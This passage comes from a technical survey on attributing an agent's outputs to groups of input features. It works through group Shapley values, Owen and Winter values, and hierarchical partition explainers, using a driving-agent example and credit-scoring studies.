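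Laberge and Pequignot present categorical inputs as an important use for this method. A system might store a traffic light's color as three numbers, for red, amber and green, exactly one of which is 1. Switching the numbers as a group avoids producing a light that is red and green at once, which could happen if they were switched separately.

*Interpretation with baseline shapley value for feature groups on tree models* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the group being scored as a single player and leaves all the other features separate. In the driving example, the car shares the 6-point interaction with one other player, $l$, and gets 3. When the light is scored, $d$ and $c$ are separate players, so the light shares the interaction with both and gets 2. The log gets 0, so the scores add up to 5 instead of 6. The method can score any one group the overseer proposes, but it does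 not divide the output among the groups of a partition.

Its advantage is speed, since the time to score one group grows at most in proportion to the number of leaves times the number of features. Xu and colleagues used the scores to select about 30% of the features in each of 20 datasets, then replaced the other features with random values. Their random forests, which combine many decision trees, kept an average accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 75.8% for the best method that scored features singly. A search based on groupShapley failed to finish within 72 hours on 16 of the datasets. But that search had to score many candidate groups, so its running time is weak evidence of how long groupShapley would take to score a few fixed ones. The accuracy results also come from finding useful sets of features, a different task from scoring components that people already recognise.

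Few capable agents are decision trees. An overseer could train a tree to imitate an agent and compute exact scores for the tree, but those scores would explain the tree's behavior, which may be quite different from the agent's, as it was in the LunarLander experiment.

### Grouping by meaning or by dependence

Jullum and colleagues propose two ways of forming groups. The first is by meaning. For a model that predicts house prices, one group might contain the house's size and age, another its distances to shops and public transport, and a third the local crime rate and air pollution. Groups can also be periods of time. In their practical paper, they explain predictions of mortgage default by dividing a year of daily bank balances into quarters. For one simulated customer with a high predicted risk, the steady decline in the last two quarters scored higher than the volatile first quarter, even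 though the volatility looked like the obvious reason for the prediction.

The second way is to group features by statistical dependence, using an algorithm that clusters correlated features, so that the credit for shared information stays in one group. The first groupShapley paper presents both options and suggests explaining the same prediction with several groupings. The practical paper recommends grouping by meaning, because clusters of correlated features often have no practical interpretation. Miroshnikov and colleagues grouped by dependence for lending models, where they wanted stable scores.

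Grouping inputs by meaning is usually the better starting point for overseeing an agent, since the overseer's questions are about cars, lights and logs. Measuring the dependence between the groups is still worthwhile because it shows how much the scores will depend on the choice of stand-in values. It doesn't show which features the agent combines, because dependence is a property of the data and an agent can combine uncorrelated inputs.

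The main example of grouping by meaning uses a public dataset of 10,302 car-insurance records with 23 features. Jullum and colleagues trained a random forest of 500 trees to predict whether a customer had made a claim. Given one customer with a claim and one without, the model ranked the first as riskier about 82% of the time. They sorted the features into three groups:

- Personal information, such as age, income, gender, marital status, children and distance to work.
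- Track record, such as recent claims, penalty points and whether the driver had lost their licence.
- Car information: the car's value, age and type, and whether it is red.

They then explained the predictions for four drivers, using only eight coalitions for each. A father with ten penalty points and a revoked licence had a predicted risk well above average, mainly because of his track record. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted risk, while his track record raised it and his car raised it to a lesser extent.

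The first driver in the example is a single mother of four, and personal information raised her predicted risk more than the other groups did. Jullum and colleagues find this unsurprising because she drives 27 miles to work and two of her children drive. But the group also includes her gender and the fact that she is a single parent, and its score does not show which of these features the model used. Distance alone is not enough to explain the score, because personal information lowered the predicted risk of another woman in the example who drives 42 miles to work. An insurer checking for discrimination would need to separate the effects of the features within the group.

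The researchers warn that grouping can disguise single contributions in this way. In the practical paper, they argue that losing detail is usually a strength because it makes people concentrate on the bigger picture. As a remedy, they suggest leaving a few features of special interest ungrouped. If the overseer of the driving agent keeps the two log fields separate, there are four groups and 16 coalitions, and the scores are 3 for the car, 3 for the light, 4 for $a$ and −4 for $b$. This works well if the overseer already has a reason to suspect the log, but the log's original score of 0 does not provide one.

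## Why a group's score differs from the sum of its members' scores

In the driving example, the car ahead has a group Shapley value of 3, but the Shapley values of its two features, $d$ and $c$, add up to 4. The light scores 3 as a group and 2 as a single feature, although it consists of the same one number in both calculations. An overseer who reads the group scores will think that the car and the light matter equally, while one who adds up the feature scores will think that the car matters twice as much.

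Both calculations are correct. The 6 points of braking appear when the last of $d$, $c$ and $l$ is added. If features are added one at a time in random order, each of the three is last in a third of the orders, so the car, which has two of them, is credited with the points in two thirds of the orders. If whole groups are added instead, the car and the light are each last in half the orders.

### The size of the gap

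The same reasoning works for any agent and any partition. The Shapley value splits each interaction $I(T)$ equally among the features in $T$, so the sum of the members' scores in a group $G$ includes a fraction $|T \cap G|/|T|$ of $I(T)$.

Now let whole groups be the players. The interaction appears once every group that holds a feature of $T$ is present, so those groups share it equally, however many features each one supplies. If $T$ touches $g(T)$ groups, each gets $1/g(T)$ of it. Subtracting one share from the other gives the gap between the group Shapley value and the summed Shapley value:

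$$\phi_G - \sum_{i \in G} \phi_i = \sum_{T \cap G \neq \emptyset} I(T)\left(\frac{1}{g(T)} - \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}\right)$$

For the car, only $\{d, c, l\}$ contributes to the gap, which is 6 × (1/2 − 2/3) = −1. For the light, the gap is 6 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1. The gaps over a whole partition always sum to zero, because both sets of scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The table shows what share of an interaction the car would get if the agent combined other sets of features.

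| Features that interact | Car's share as a group | Car's share as a sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d, c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $d, l$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $d, l, a$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| $d, c, a, b$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $d, c, l$ | 1/2 | 2/3 | −1/6 |
| $d, l, a, b$ | 1/3 | 1/4 | +1/12 |

An interaction among features in one group creates no gap between the group's score and the sum of its members' scores, because the group gets all of it either way. An interaction between two features in different groups creates no gap either, because each group gets half. More generally, there is no gap whenever an interaction involves the same number of features from each group represented in it. A gap requires an interaction among at least three features, spread unevenly over at least two groups.

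Au and colleagues published a version of this derivation for scores that divide up a model's predictive performance instead of a single output. They find that subtracting the sum of the members' scores from the group's score cancels single-feature effects, interactions within a group and two-way interactions between groups, leaving some higher-order interactions between groups. They suggest using this difference to measure those interactions.

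That works in one direction only. If the scores are exact, a gap does prove that the agent's output involves an interaction of three or more features across groups. But the absence of a gap proves little, because an evenly spread interaction such as $\{d, c, a, b\}$ leaves none, and two uneven ones can cancel. If the driving agent also braked 6 points less whenever $d$, $c$ and $a$ were all present, the car's gap would be −1 + 1 = 0. (The light would still have a gap of 1 and the log a gap of −1, so it helps to check every group.)

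### Which share is the right one

The formula shows how the scores differ, but it doesn't determine which one to use. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) compares several group scores by how much weight each gives an interaction. If $q$ of an interaction's $t$ features are in the group, summing the members' scores gives the interaction weight $q/t$. Merging the group into one player while all other features stay separate gives it weight $1/(t-q+1)$. Xu and colleagues also merged groups this way for tree models, which is why their scores for the driving example did not add up to 6.

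Merging and adding also agree when every interaction is between two features, but they differ when an output needs three or more. Kępczyński and Skibski show that if a group's score must be proportional to its size whenever the output requires every feature, and the score also meets some standard requirements, then it has to be the sum of the members' scores. They also show that merging follows from the principle that a group should get exactly the amount it adds if that amount is the same whatever else is present.

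Adding up members' scores can easily break the second principle. Suppose an agent brakes by 6 points if log field $a$ and the light are both present, unless log field $b$ is present too. Its interactions are 6 for $\{a, l\}$ and −6 for $\{a, b, l\}$. Adding or removing the whole log never changes the output, so the log's group score is 0. But splitting each interaction equally among its inputs gives $a$ a score of 3 − 2 = 1 and $b$ a score of −2, for a sum of −1. An overseer deciding whether to disconnect the log would want the group score of 0. An overseer checking whether the agent reads the log at all would learn more from the separate scores of 1 and −2 than from either total.

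Kępczyński and Skibski are not satisfied with either score. In one example, players 1 and 2 jointly produce one unit of a good, and players 3 and 4 produce another. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} both score 1, whether we add the members' scores or merge the members into one player. Yet losing players 1 and 3 stops all production, while losing 1 and 2 stops only half of it.

Kępczyński and Skibski's alternative, the Union Shapley value, removes the group's members one at a time and adds up the Shapley value each has just before it is removed. It gives {1, 2} a score of 1/2 and {1, 3} a score of 1. The car in the driving example gets 2, because $d$ is worth 2 and $c$ is worth nothing once $d$ is removed. This score reflects shared dependence better, but it doesn't divide up the whole output. The car and the light would get 2 each and the log 0, leaving 2 of the 6 points unassigned. They have not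 yet tested it on the features of a trained model.

### When the two scores are certain to agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that the group score and the summed score are equal under two conditions. The first is that the model is additive across groups,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_{G_i}(x_{G_i})$$

where each $f_{G_i}$ uses the features of one group only, though it may combine them in any way. The second is that the groups are statistically independent of one another. Each group's score is then the output of its own part of the model minus that part's average output. A single feature's Shapley value also becomes much cheaper, because only the other features in its group matter. For 50 features in ten groups of five, each score needs 16 terms instead of $2^{49}$.

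The first condition rules out interactions that the model itself creates between groups. The proof needs the second because Jullum and colleagues use conditional draws, which can create interactions even when the model has none. Suppose that three sensors always give the same reading, with an average of 0, and that the model outputs $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3$. All three now read 1. With conditional draws, knowing one sensor's reading determines the other two, so the output is 6 once any sensor is present. Each sensor gets a Shapley value of 2. If the first two sensors form one group and the third forms another, the scores in the first group sum to 4, but the group itself scores 3 because either group alone produces the full 6. These scores match those in the car example, even though this model only adds its inputs.

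Filling in the missing features with independent draws or a fixed baseline removes this gap, and the first group scores 4 both ways. Each part of an additive model then depends only on which of its own features are present, so the second condition is unnecessary. An overseer who finds a gap should therefore check how the missing features were filled in before concluding that the agent combines components.

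As Jullum and colleagues point out, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The gap formula shows one way to relax them, because the gap depends on whether $v$ contains unevenly spread interactions. For example, a model that multiplies one feature of the car by one feature of the light violates additivity but leaves no gap, provided the features are independent.

### What the simulations found

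Jullum and colleagues also measured the gap in simulations where they deliberately broke the conditions. They generated 10 features from a Gaussian distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the same correlation between every pair, ranging from 0 to 0.9. One partition had three groups, with 4, 4 and 2 features, and the other had five pairs. For 100 test observations, they computed both scores for every group and averaged the absolute difference over the groups. They rescaled all the models to the same standard deviation to make the differences comparable.

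The first experiment used three linear regression models: one with no interactions, one with products of features within the same group, and one with products of features from different groups, such as $x_1 x_5$. When the features were independent, the gap was close to zero for all three models. It grew as the correlation increased, and the products between groups made no visible difference. This is what the formula predicts, since each of those products involves one feature from each of two groups.

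The second experiment replaced the linear terms with cosines and each product $ab$ with $ab + ab^2 + a^2b$. The model with no interactions and the one with interactions within groups behaved much like their linear counterparts. But the model with interactions between groups had a large gap even when the features were independent, and stronger correlation did not increase it.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the derivation. The new terms are more curved, but each still involves only two features. If those features are independent, each term can contribute to $v$ only through the two features separately and through the pair. None of these contributions creates a difference under either partition, so the true difference should be zero.

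Sampling error is one possible cause. Jullum and colleagues estimated each conditional average from 1,000 random draws, so their measured gap is never exactly zero, and terms such as $ab^2$ vary more than plain products. But their results don't establish this explanation, and it is less convincing because the model with interactions inside groups used the same kind of terms and the same number of draws without showing a comparable gap. The experiment is weak evidence for their broader conclusion, that non-additive models often make the two scores differ, until someone repeats it. That conclusion is still correct for interactions like the one in the driving example, which the simulations did not include.

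A third experiment fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups. When the correlation between groups was weak, the gap was small despite the strong correlation within them. The gap for pairs grew only when the correlation between groups was strong, while the gap for the three larger groups grew with any increase in that correlation. The three-group partition also had a larger gap in the first experiment. Jullum and colleagues suggest that the summed scores vary more when a group has more features. Uneven coverage may also contribute, because a group of four can supply three or four features to one interaction, whereas a pair can supply at most two.

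One objection to preferring the sum of the members' scores is that it takes longer to compute, which is a real disadvantage when there are many features. Another is that the sum is not a Shapley value of the game in which groups are the players. But this objection only restates the decision to treat groups as the players, and an overseer still needs a reason for that decision.

### Interactions that cover only part of a group

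In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) also try to explain why a group's score differs from the sum of its members' scores, which they call a conflict of attributions. Unlike the explanation above, theirs uses a new score for the group instead of the group Shapley value.

One method describes a model's output with two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction, the kind used so far, has an effect only if all its features are present. In "It was raining cats and dogs outside", a language model needs all four words of the idiom to recognise heavy rain. An OR interaction has an effect if any of its features is present. In a film review that contains "boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to signal a negative opinion. Many mixtures of the two kinds can reproduce the same outputs, so the method looks for the mixture with the smallest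 total strength.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the Shapley value divides both kinds equally among their features. They then define the coalition attribution of a group as

$$\varphi(G) = \sum_{T \supseteq G} \frac{|G|}{|T|}\,\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(T) + I_{\text{or}}(T)\bigr]$$

A group's score includes only interactions that contain the whole group, while the sum of its members' Shapley values also includes interactions that contain only some of the members. These partial interactions account for the entire difference between the two.

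In the driving example, the only interaction that involves the car contains both $d$ and $c$. The car's coalition attribution is therefore 6 × 2/3 = 4, the same as its summed score, so there is no conflict in Zheng and colleagues' sense. Interactions that partly cover a group explain why its coalition attribution can differ from its summed score, but they do not explain why the car's group Shapley value is 3 instead of 4.

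The scores differ more for other groups. The table's third row adds a field for the car's colour, which the agent ignores, and the last row groups the light with log field $a$.

| Group | Group Shapley value | Summed Shapley value | Coalition attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car $\{d, c\}$ | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Log $\{a, b\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car with its colour | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Light and field $a$ | 7 | 6 | 0 |

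If an agent ignores even one feature in a group, the group's coalition attribution is zero, because no interaction contains that feature. Zheng and colleagues list this among the properties a reliable score should have. But it would be a serious problem for an overseer who used the score to measure how much a component matters. For example, the roadworks as a whole would have a coalition attribution of zero for the PlanT successor that reacted to traffic cones but ignored the warning sign.

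Kępczyński and Skibski distinguish scores that measure a group's total worth from scores that measure synergy, meaning how much the group's members do together. For AND interactions, the coalition attribution has the same formula as one of the scores they class as synergy measures. Read as a measure of synergy, zero is a sensible score for the light and field $a$, which affect the braking separately.

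The coalition attribution is probably most useful for judging a proposed group. Zheng and colleagues define a measure, $Q$, that compares the strength of the interactions containing the whole group with the strength of all the interactions that touch it:

$$Q(G) = \frac{\sum_{T \supseteq G} \frac{|G|}{|T|}\,\bigl(|I_{\text{and}}(T)| + |I_{\text{or}}(T)|\bigr)}{\sum_{T \cap G \neq \emptyset} \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}\,\bigl(|I_{\text{and}}(T)| + |I_{\text{or}}(T)|\bigr)}$$

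$Q$ is 1 if the model always uses the group's features together and 0 if it never does. The car in the driving example gets 4/4 = 1. The log gets 0/8 = 0, because the absolute values stop the effects of $a$ and $b$ from cancelling. An overseer who saw that the log's score and $Q$ were both 0 would know that the log contains features with separate effects. If the model ignored both fields, $Q$ would be 0/0, which is undefined. However, $Q$ would also be 0 if both fields pushed the braking in the same direction, so a low value does not show that effects cancelled.

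To test the measure, Zheng and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce 20 artificial functions, each a weighted sum of products of inputs that are either 0 or 1. The products are the true interactions, so the correct groups are known. The average $Q$ was 0.948 for groups that always appeared whole, 0.590 for groups that appeared whole in some interactions and in part in others, and 0.013 for groups that only appeared in part. For the functions themselves, the first and last values would be exactly 1 and 0 by definition. The experiment therefore shows that the networks learned the intended interactions and that the method recovered them, but not that $Q$ identifies useful groups in a model whose interactions are unknown.

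The experiments with language are closer to that situation. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, BERT-large and LLaMA, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and selected 10 words from each review as the inputs. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a $Q$ of 0.743 in BERT-large and 0.746 in LLaMA. "Rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, had a $Q$ of 0.425 in BERT-large. The first phrase scored higher, as expected, but the phrases come from different reviews and differ in how strongly they express an opinion. Comparing "rivaling blair" with "blair witch" in the same sentence would be a better test.

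They also applied the method to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than people do. After the program played 40 moves against itself, professional players chose five white and five black stones from one area of the board. The researchers removed these stones in different combinations, left the rest of the board unchanged, and recorded how the program's estimate of White's chances changed. They then computed coalition attributions for groups of stones. A positive score means that the group favours White.

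Some of the groups were classic shapes that the professionals had marked. Others were the strongest interactions in the program, included because Zheng and colleagues recognised that KataGo might not process the board as people do. An overseer of any capable agent has the same reason to look beyond familiar groups. However, the computation needed to measure interactions is a major obstacle. Ten stones already form 1,024 combinations, and the researchers limited themselves to one local position for this reason.

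One can also merge two groups that interact strongly, much as *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives interacting features a joint score.

### Changing how a component is recorded

The best argument for the group Shapley value comes from credit scoring. In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) consider a lender that counts payments less than three months overdue separately from those more than three months overdue. Another lender might record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months overdue. Both records contain the same information, so the score for an applicant's payment history should be the same either way.

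Their example is a model that predicts the probability of default as

$$p = \sigma(x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 10)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two counts, $x_3$ is a feature outside the group, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The applicant has $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 40$ and $x_3 = 20$, and the baseline is zero for all three. Either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone is enough to bring the predicted probability close to 1, and $x_1$ is already at its baseline. So $x_2$ and $x_3$ get about 1/2 each, and the payment history has a summed score of about 1/2.

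In the second record, the total and the number more than three months overdue are both 40. The equivalent model adds the two numbers to $x_3$, and any one of the three features is enough. Each gets a score of about 1/3, so the summed score for the payment history rises to about 2/3. The payment history's group Shapley value is about 1/2 for both records.

The group score stays the same because it is calculated using only whole payment histories, either the applicant's actual one or the baseline. Both formats describe these two histories equally well, so the model's outputs are identical. The summed score also requires mixtures of actual and baseline values, which depend on the format. One mixture in the second format has 40 payments more than three months overdue but a total of zero. Chen and colleagues prove that reversibly re-encoding the inputs within a group never changes the group's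 score.

Ratios cause a similar problem. In an example about company bankruptcy, replacing retained earnings with the ratio of retained earnings to total assets lowers the summed score from about 0.66 to 0.50. Chen and colleagues also sum scores from Integrated Gradients, a method that measures the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Those sums stay the same when the way late payments are counted changes, but switching to a ratio lowers them from about 0.58 to 0.49.

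Agents' observations involve many such choices. An engineer can give a vehicle's position as two coordinates or as a distance and an angle. The number of fields also matters. If the observation described the car ahead with six numbers, as in PlanT, and the agent needed all six and the light to brake, the car's summed score would be 6 × 6/7, or about 5.1, and the light's about 0.9. Scored as groups, they would still get 3 each. It seems wrong for the car to get more credit and the light less just because the sensor reports more numbers for the car.

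Chen and colleagues' second argument is about monotonicity. If a model's predicted risk never falls when a feature increases, they expect the score of the group containing that feature not to fall either. They give an example with the number of late payments, the amount overdue and an external credit score, where the first two raise the risk and the third lowers it:

$$p = \sigma(10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10x_3 - 10)$$

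One applicant has the values (2, 2, 2) and another has (4, 2, 2). The second has more late payments, but the summed score for the first two features is lower, at about 1.17 instead of about 1.33. The predicted probability is close to 1 for both applicants, so each applicant's three scores must add up to about 1. The first applicant's credit score gets a score of −0.33. The second applicant's late payments alone are enough to outweigh the credit score, so the credit score gets only −0.17 and the total for the other two features is lower.

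The group Shapley value is about 1 for both applicants. It cannot fall in such a case, because increasing a feature in the group can only raise the outputs in which the group is present and does not affect the others. It also cannot fall when a payment moves into a more serious category. When Chen and colleagues compare an applicant with three payments in each overdue category to one with all six in the worse category, the summed score falls from about 1.25 to 1, while the group score stays at about 1.

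The same problem occurred in a model trained on a public credit dataset with 10 features. Moving one of an applicant's nine late payments from the 30-to-59-day category to the 60-to-89-day category made the payment record worse, but the sum of the payment history features' scores fell. The group score did not fall. Because this is a single applicant, it shows that the problem can occur in a trained model but not how often it does.

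These results give an overseer who wants to compare components a good reason to use the group score. It depends on what the agent does with and without each whole component, not on how an engineer divided the component into numbers. The summed score, by contrast, does not change when someone regroups the other features, which is why Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) defend it in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. Chen and colleagues' guarantee also covers only changes within a group. If an engineer replaced the distance to the car ahead with the distance between that car and the traffic light, the new number would describe both components, and the overseer would have to decide which group it belongs to.

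## Owen values and nested groups

A group's score doesn't show how much each feature in the group contributes. For example, the log scores 0 even though the agent uses both of its fields. The Owen value keeps the group scores and divides each one among the group's features, which gives the log's fields 4 and −4.

### Dividing credit in two stages

Guillermo Owen introduced the Owen value in 1977 for games in which some players have agreed in advance to act together. For an agent, the overseer's groups of features take the place of these groups of players. The features again switch from baseline to their actual values one at a time in random order, but once one member of a group has switched, the rest of the group must follow before another group can start. With the groups $\{d, c\}$, $\{l\}$ and $\{a, b\}$, the order $d, c, b, a, l$ is allowed, but $d, l, c, a, b$ is not, because $l$ interrupts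 the first group. This rule leaves 24 of the 120 possible orders. A feature's Owen value is its average effect on the output over those 24 orders.

For a feature $i$ in group $G_j$, one of $k$ groups, Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, give the formula as

$$\Omega_i = \sum_{H \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{G_j\}} \; \sum_{S \subseteq G_j \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|H|!\,(k-|H|-1)!}{k!} \cdot \frac{|S|!\,(|G_j|-|S|-1)!}{|G_j|!}\,\bigl[v(\cup H \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(\cup H \cup S)\bigr]$$

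Here $H$ is the set of groups completed before $G_j$ starts, $\cup H$ is the set of their features, and $S$ contains the members of $G_j$ that arrive before $i$. The first fraction is a share of the orderings of the groups, and the second is a share of the orderings within $G_j$.

In the driving example, the light comes before the car in half the group orders, and $c$ comes before $d$ in half the orders within the car. So $d$ comes last of the three in a quarter of the orders, and it gets 6 × 1/4 = 1.5.

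| Feature | Shapley value | Owen value | Group Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ | 2 | 1.5 | car: 3 |
| Closing speed $c$ | 2 | 1.5 | |
| Traffic light $l$ | 2 | 3 | light: 3 |
| Log field $a$ | 4 | 4 | log: 0 |
| Log field $b$ | −4 | −4 | |

The Owen values in a group add up to the group's Shapley value. Owen values use only orders in which the members of a group arrive consecutively, so the members' separate changes add up to the change made by the whole group. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) shows this for groups of two, where each member's score is the average of its effects with and without its partner. Adding the two scores cancels the outputs with only one member present and leaves the effect of the pair.

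Sussek and Heindorf also describe an equivalent calculation that makes the two stages explicit. It first finds, for each subset of the group's members, the Shapley value the group would have if only those members existed. It then treats these values as the payoffs of a new game among the members. The log's Shapley value would be 4 with only $a$, −4 with only $b$, and 0 with both. Field $a$ therefore adds 4 if it comes first and 0 − (−4) = 4 if it comes second, so its Owen value is 4.

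Owen values also resolve a difficulty from the previous section. One agent there brakes by 6 points if $a$ and the light are present and $b$ is absent. The Shapley values of its two log fields, 1 and −2, did not add up to the log's group score of 0. Their Owen values, 1.5 and −1.5, add up to 0 and still show that the agent reads both fields.

As *Dimensions of Power* (2026) points out, the Owen value equals the Shapley value if every feature is its own group or if all features are in one group. For other partitions, it doesn't guarantee symmetry between features in different groups. In the driving example, $d$ and $l$ have identical effects on the output, but $l$ gets twice as much credit because it doesn't share its group's total with another feature. Comparisons are therefore safe between features within a group and between groups, but not between a feature of the car and a feature of the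 light.

Sussek and Heindorf applied the method to neural networks that predict links in graphs that change over time, using data from Wikipedia, Reddit and online courses. Each past event is a group that contains its timestamp, its other features and the node it came from. The scores within events revealed that a commonly used implementation of one of these neural networks extracted the timestamps incorrectly. A single score per event would have combined the timestamp's contribution with those of the event's other inputs.

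The second stage adds computation, but the increase is small compared with what single-feature Shapley values require. For the PlanT scene, exact Owen values need about 3 million coalitions, a few hundred times as many as the group scores need. Sussek and Heindorf reduce this number by sampling some coalitions of the other groups and some of the group's own members. The number of runs is roughly the product of the two sample sizes.

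### Groups inside groups

Components often have parts of their own. A street scene contains vehicles, for example, and each vehicle has a position and a speed. *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (Winter, 1989) extends Owen's value to any number of levels. It counts only the orders in which the members of each group, at every level, appear consecutively. *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Fulop, 2024) gives the example of trade relations, with free-trade areas at the top, then countries, states, regions and municipalities.

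The nested groups form a tree, with all the features at the root and single features at the ends. The rule is simplest when every branch splits in two. Suppose branch $B$ splits into $B_1$ and $B_2$, feature $i$ is in $B_1$, and $Q$ is the set of features outside $B$ that are already present. Then

$$\Omega_i(Q, B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q, B_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup B_2, B_1)$$

so the score is the average of two cases, one with the neighbouring branch absent and one with it present. The same rule applies inside $B_1$ until only $i$ is left, and at that point the score is the change in output when $i$ joins $Q$.

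The SHAP package's "partition explainer" applies this rule. Its documentation calls the results Owen values, but Fulop shows that they are Winter values when the tree has several levels. The explainer works down the tree as follows.

1. Run the agent with every feature at baseline and again with every feature present.
2. Split the root into its two branches and run the agent with only the first branch present, then with only the second.
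3. From these four outputs, calculate how much each branch changes the output with its neighbour absent and with its neighbour present. Each case gets half the weight.
4. Split each branch in the same way, once for each case. Every split takes two more runs.
5. Stop at single features, or when the budget of runs is used up. If a branch still has several features, divide its change equally among them.

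In the driving example, the root could split into "traffic" $\{d, c, l\}$ and the log, and traffic could then split into the car and the light. The first four runs output 0 with nothing, 6 with everything, 6 with traffic alone and 0 with the log alone. The full calculation takes 20 runs instead of 32 and gives the same scores as the Owen values in the table.

A balanced tree with $n$ features takes $\tfrac{2}{3}(n^2-1)$ runs after the first two, so 64 features take about 2,700 runs instead of $2^{64}$. But a tree that splits off one feature at a time needs all $2^n$ runs. Even a balanced tree would need about 1.7 billion runs for a complete image of 224 × 224 pixels, so people usually limit the runs to a few hundred or a thousand and accept that many pixels will share a branch's score.

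An overseer can also supply a tree with more than two branches at a split. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* does this for a model that predicts house prices from eight features. Exact Shapley values for 99 districts took 10.1 seconds, while scores from a binary tree took 2.1 seconds, not counting the time to build the tree. Two trees that grouped the features by meaning, such as location and house characteristics, took about 3.9 seconds each. Each additional branch at a split doubles the computation for that split.

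Miroshnikov and colleagues build their trees from statistical dependence, so that strongly dependent features join near the bottom. An analyst can then cut the tree at a chosen height and report a single score for each branch.

### The same feature under a different tree

The tree affects the scores as well as the amount of computation. The table shows how the 6 points of braking in the driving example are divided among the features, depending on which two features the overseer groups together.

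| Features grouped first | $d$ | $c$ | $l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ and $c$ (the car) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| $d$ and $l$ | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| $c$ and $l$ | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent and the scene are the same in every row, so the closing speed gets twice as much credit in the second row as in the first only because the overseer grouped the distance with something else. The log fields always get 4 and −4, since they don't interact with anything. The first three rows average to the fourth. This is an instance of a general result in *Applied cooperative game theory* (Wiese, 2010) that the Shapley value is an average of Owen values over different partitions.

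A feature's score can change even if its own group stays the same. Wiese's example is a game with one powerful player and several weak ones. In a version with sensors, an agent brakes if its main sensor and at least one of four backup sensors report an obstacle, or if all four backups do. The main sensor's Shapley value is 3/5 of the braking. Its Owen value is 1/3 if the overseer puts the backups in two groups, and 0 if they are all in one group. The score of 0 is correct as long as the backups work or fail together, but if only one failed, the agent would need the main sensor to brake.

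SHAP's demo suggests that scores from a tree should stay close to Shapley values because the calculation includes a feature's effect with all the others absent and with all of them present, and these two effects supposedly bound its score. The agent that brakes for $a$ and the light unless $b$ is present is a counterexample. Adding field $a$ first or last changes nothing, but its Shapley value is 1 and its Owen value is 1.5. Fulop found that the two kinds of score were close for the house-price model, so the approximation may often be good, but including the two extremes doesn't guarantee it.

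Restricting the combinations can also help expose a model's bias. Fulop repeated an attack on SHAP in which a model uses only a defendant's race to predict reoffending, but behaves differently when an input looks artificial. KernelSHAP, which combines features freely, gave large scores to other features, which hid the bias. The partition explainer gave race a large score. Fulop hypothesized that inputs that respect the tree look more like real people. However, this was only one attack, and its designers had not aimed it at the partition explainer.

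### Skipping branches that look unimportant

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategy for a limited budget that always splits the branch with the largest total score. This is efficient if a small total means that nothing inside the branch matters. In the driving example, though, the log's total is 0 whether or not the traffic features are present, so the log would be split last. If the budget ran out before then, each log field would get half of 0, and the result would look the same as for an agent that ignores the log.

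The pseudo-code in the appendix to *ShapBPT* uses a different order, based on the weight of each branch in the average. That order would work through the tree level by level and reach the log much sooner. An overseer therefore needs to know the order and the budget as well as the tree. A simple safeguard is to require at least one split of every branch that matches a component, whatever the branch's total. Two more runs, one with only $a$ present and one with only $b$, are enough to reveal the opposing effects in the log.

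h-Shap, an earlier method for images, discards unpromising branches for good. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, divide an image into four quadrants, compute the quadrants' Shapley values from 16 coalitions, and continue only inside quadrants that score above a threshold. Everything outside the current quadrant stays at baseline. When the pieces reach a minimum size, the surviving ones share the credit equally. If $k$ pixels matter in an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, this takes at most $160k$ runs.

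h-Shap gives exact Shapley values under the strong assumption that the model outputs 1 if at least one important pixel is present and 0 otherwise. A model that detects whether a blood sample contains any infected cell roughly fits this description, as long as the pieces are no smaller than a cell. Under this assumption, effects can't cancel, so a region that scores 0 contains nothing important. The important pixels are interchangeable, so if there are $k$ of them, each has a Shapley value of $1/k$. To get these exact values, h-Shap must use a threshold of 0 and continue down to single pixels.

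The driving agent violates the assumption because its braking needs several features together. On the tree above, h-Shap's procedure would first discard the log and keep the car and the light, which score 3 each. It would then test the car's features, $d$ and $c$, with the light at baseline. Neither would have any effect, so it would discard both, leaving the light with all the credit. The partition explainer avoids this because it also tests the car's features with the light present.

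Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks that suit it, which were finding crosses among colored shapes (600 images), malaria-infected cells in blood smears (107 images) and green lights in street scenes (300 images). They compared it with SHAP's partition explainer, two gradient-based SHAP methods, LIME, which scores image regions by hiding them, and Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal activity. h-Shap was almost 100 times faster than the other Shapley-based methods, and its F1 score, which measures how well the highlighted pixels match the true objects, was more than 10 times higher. But with a minimum size of 5 pixels, the explanation failed for one infected cell because the model could not recognise the cell from such a small piece.

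### Building a tree for an image

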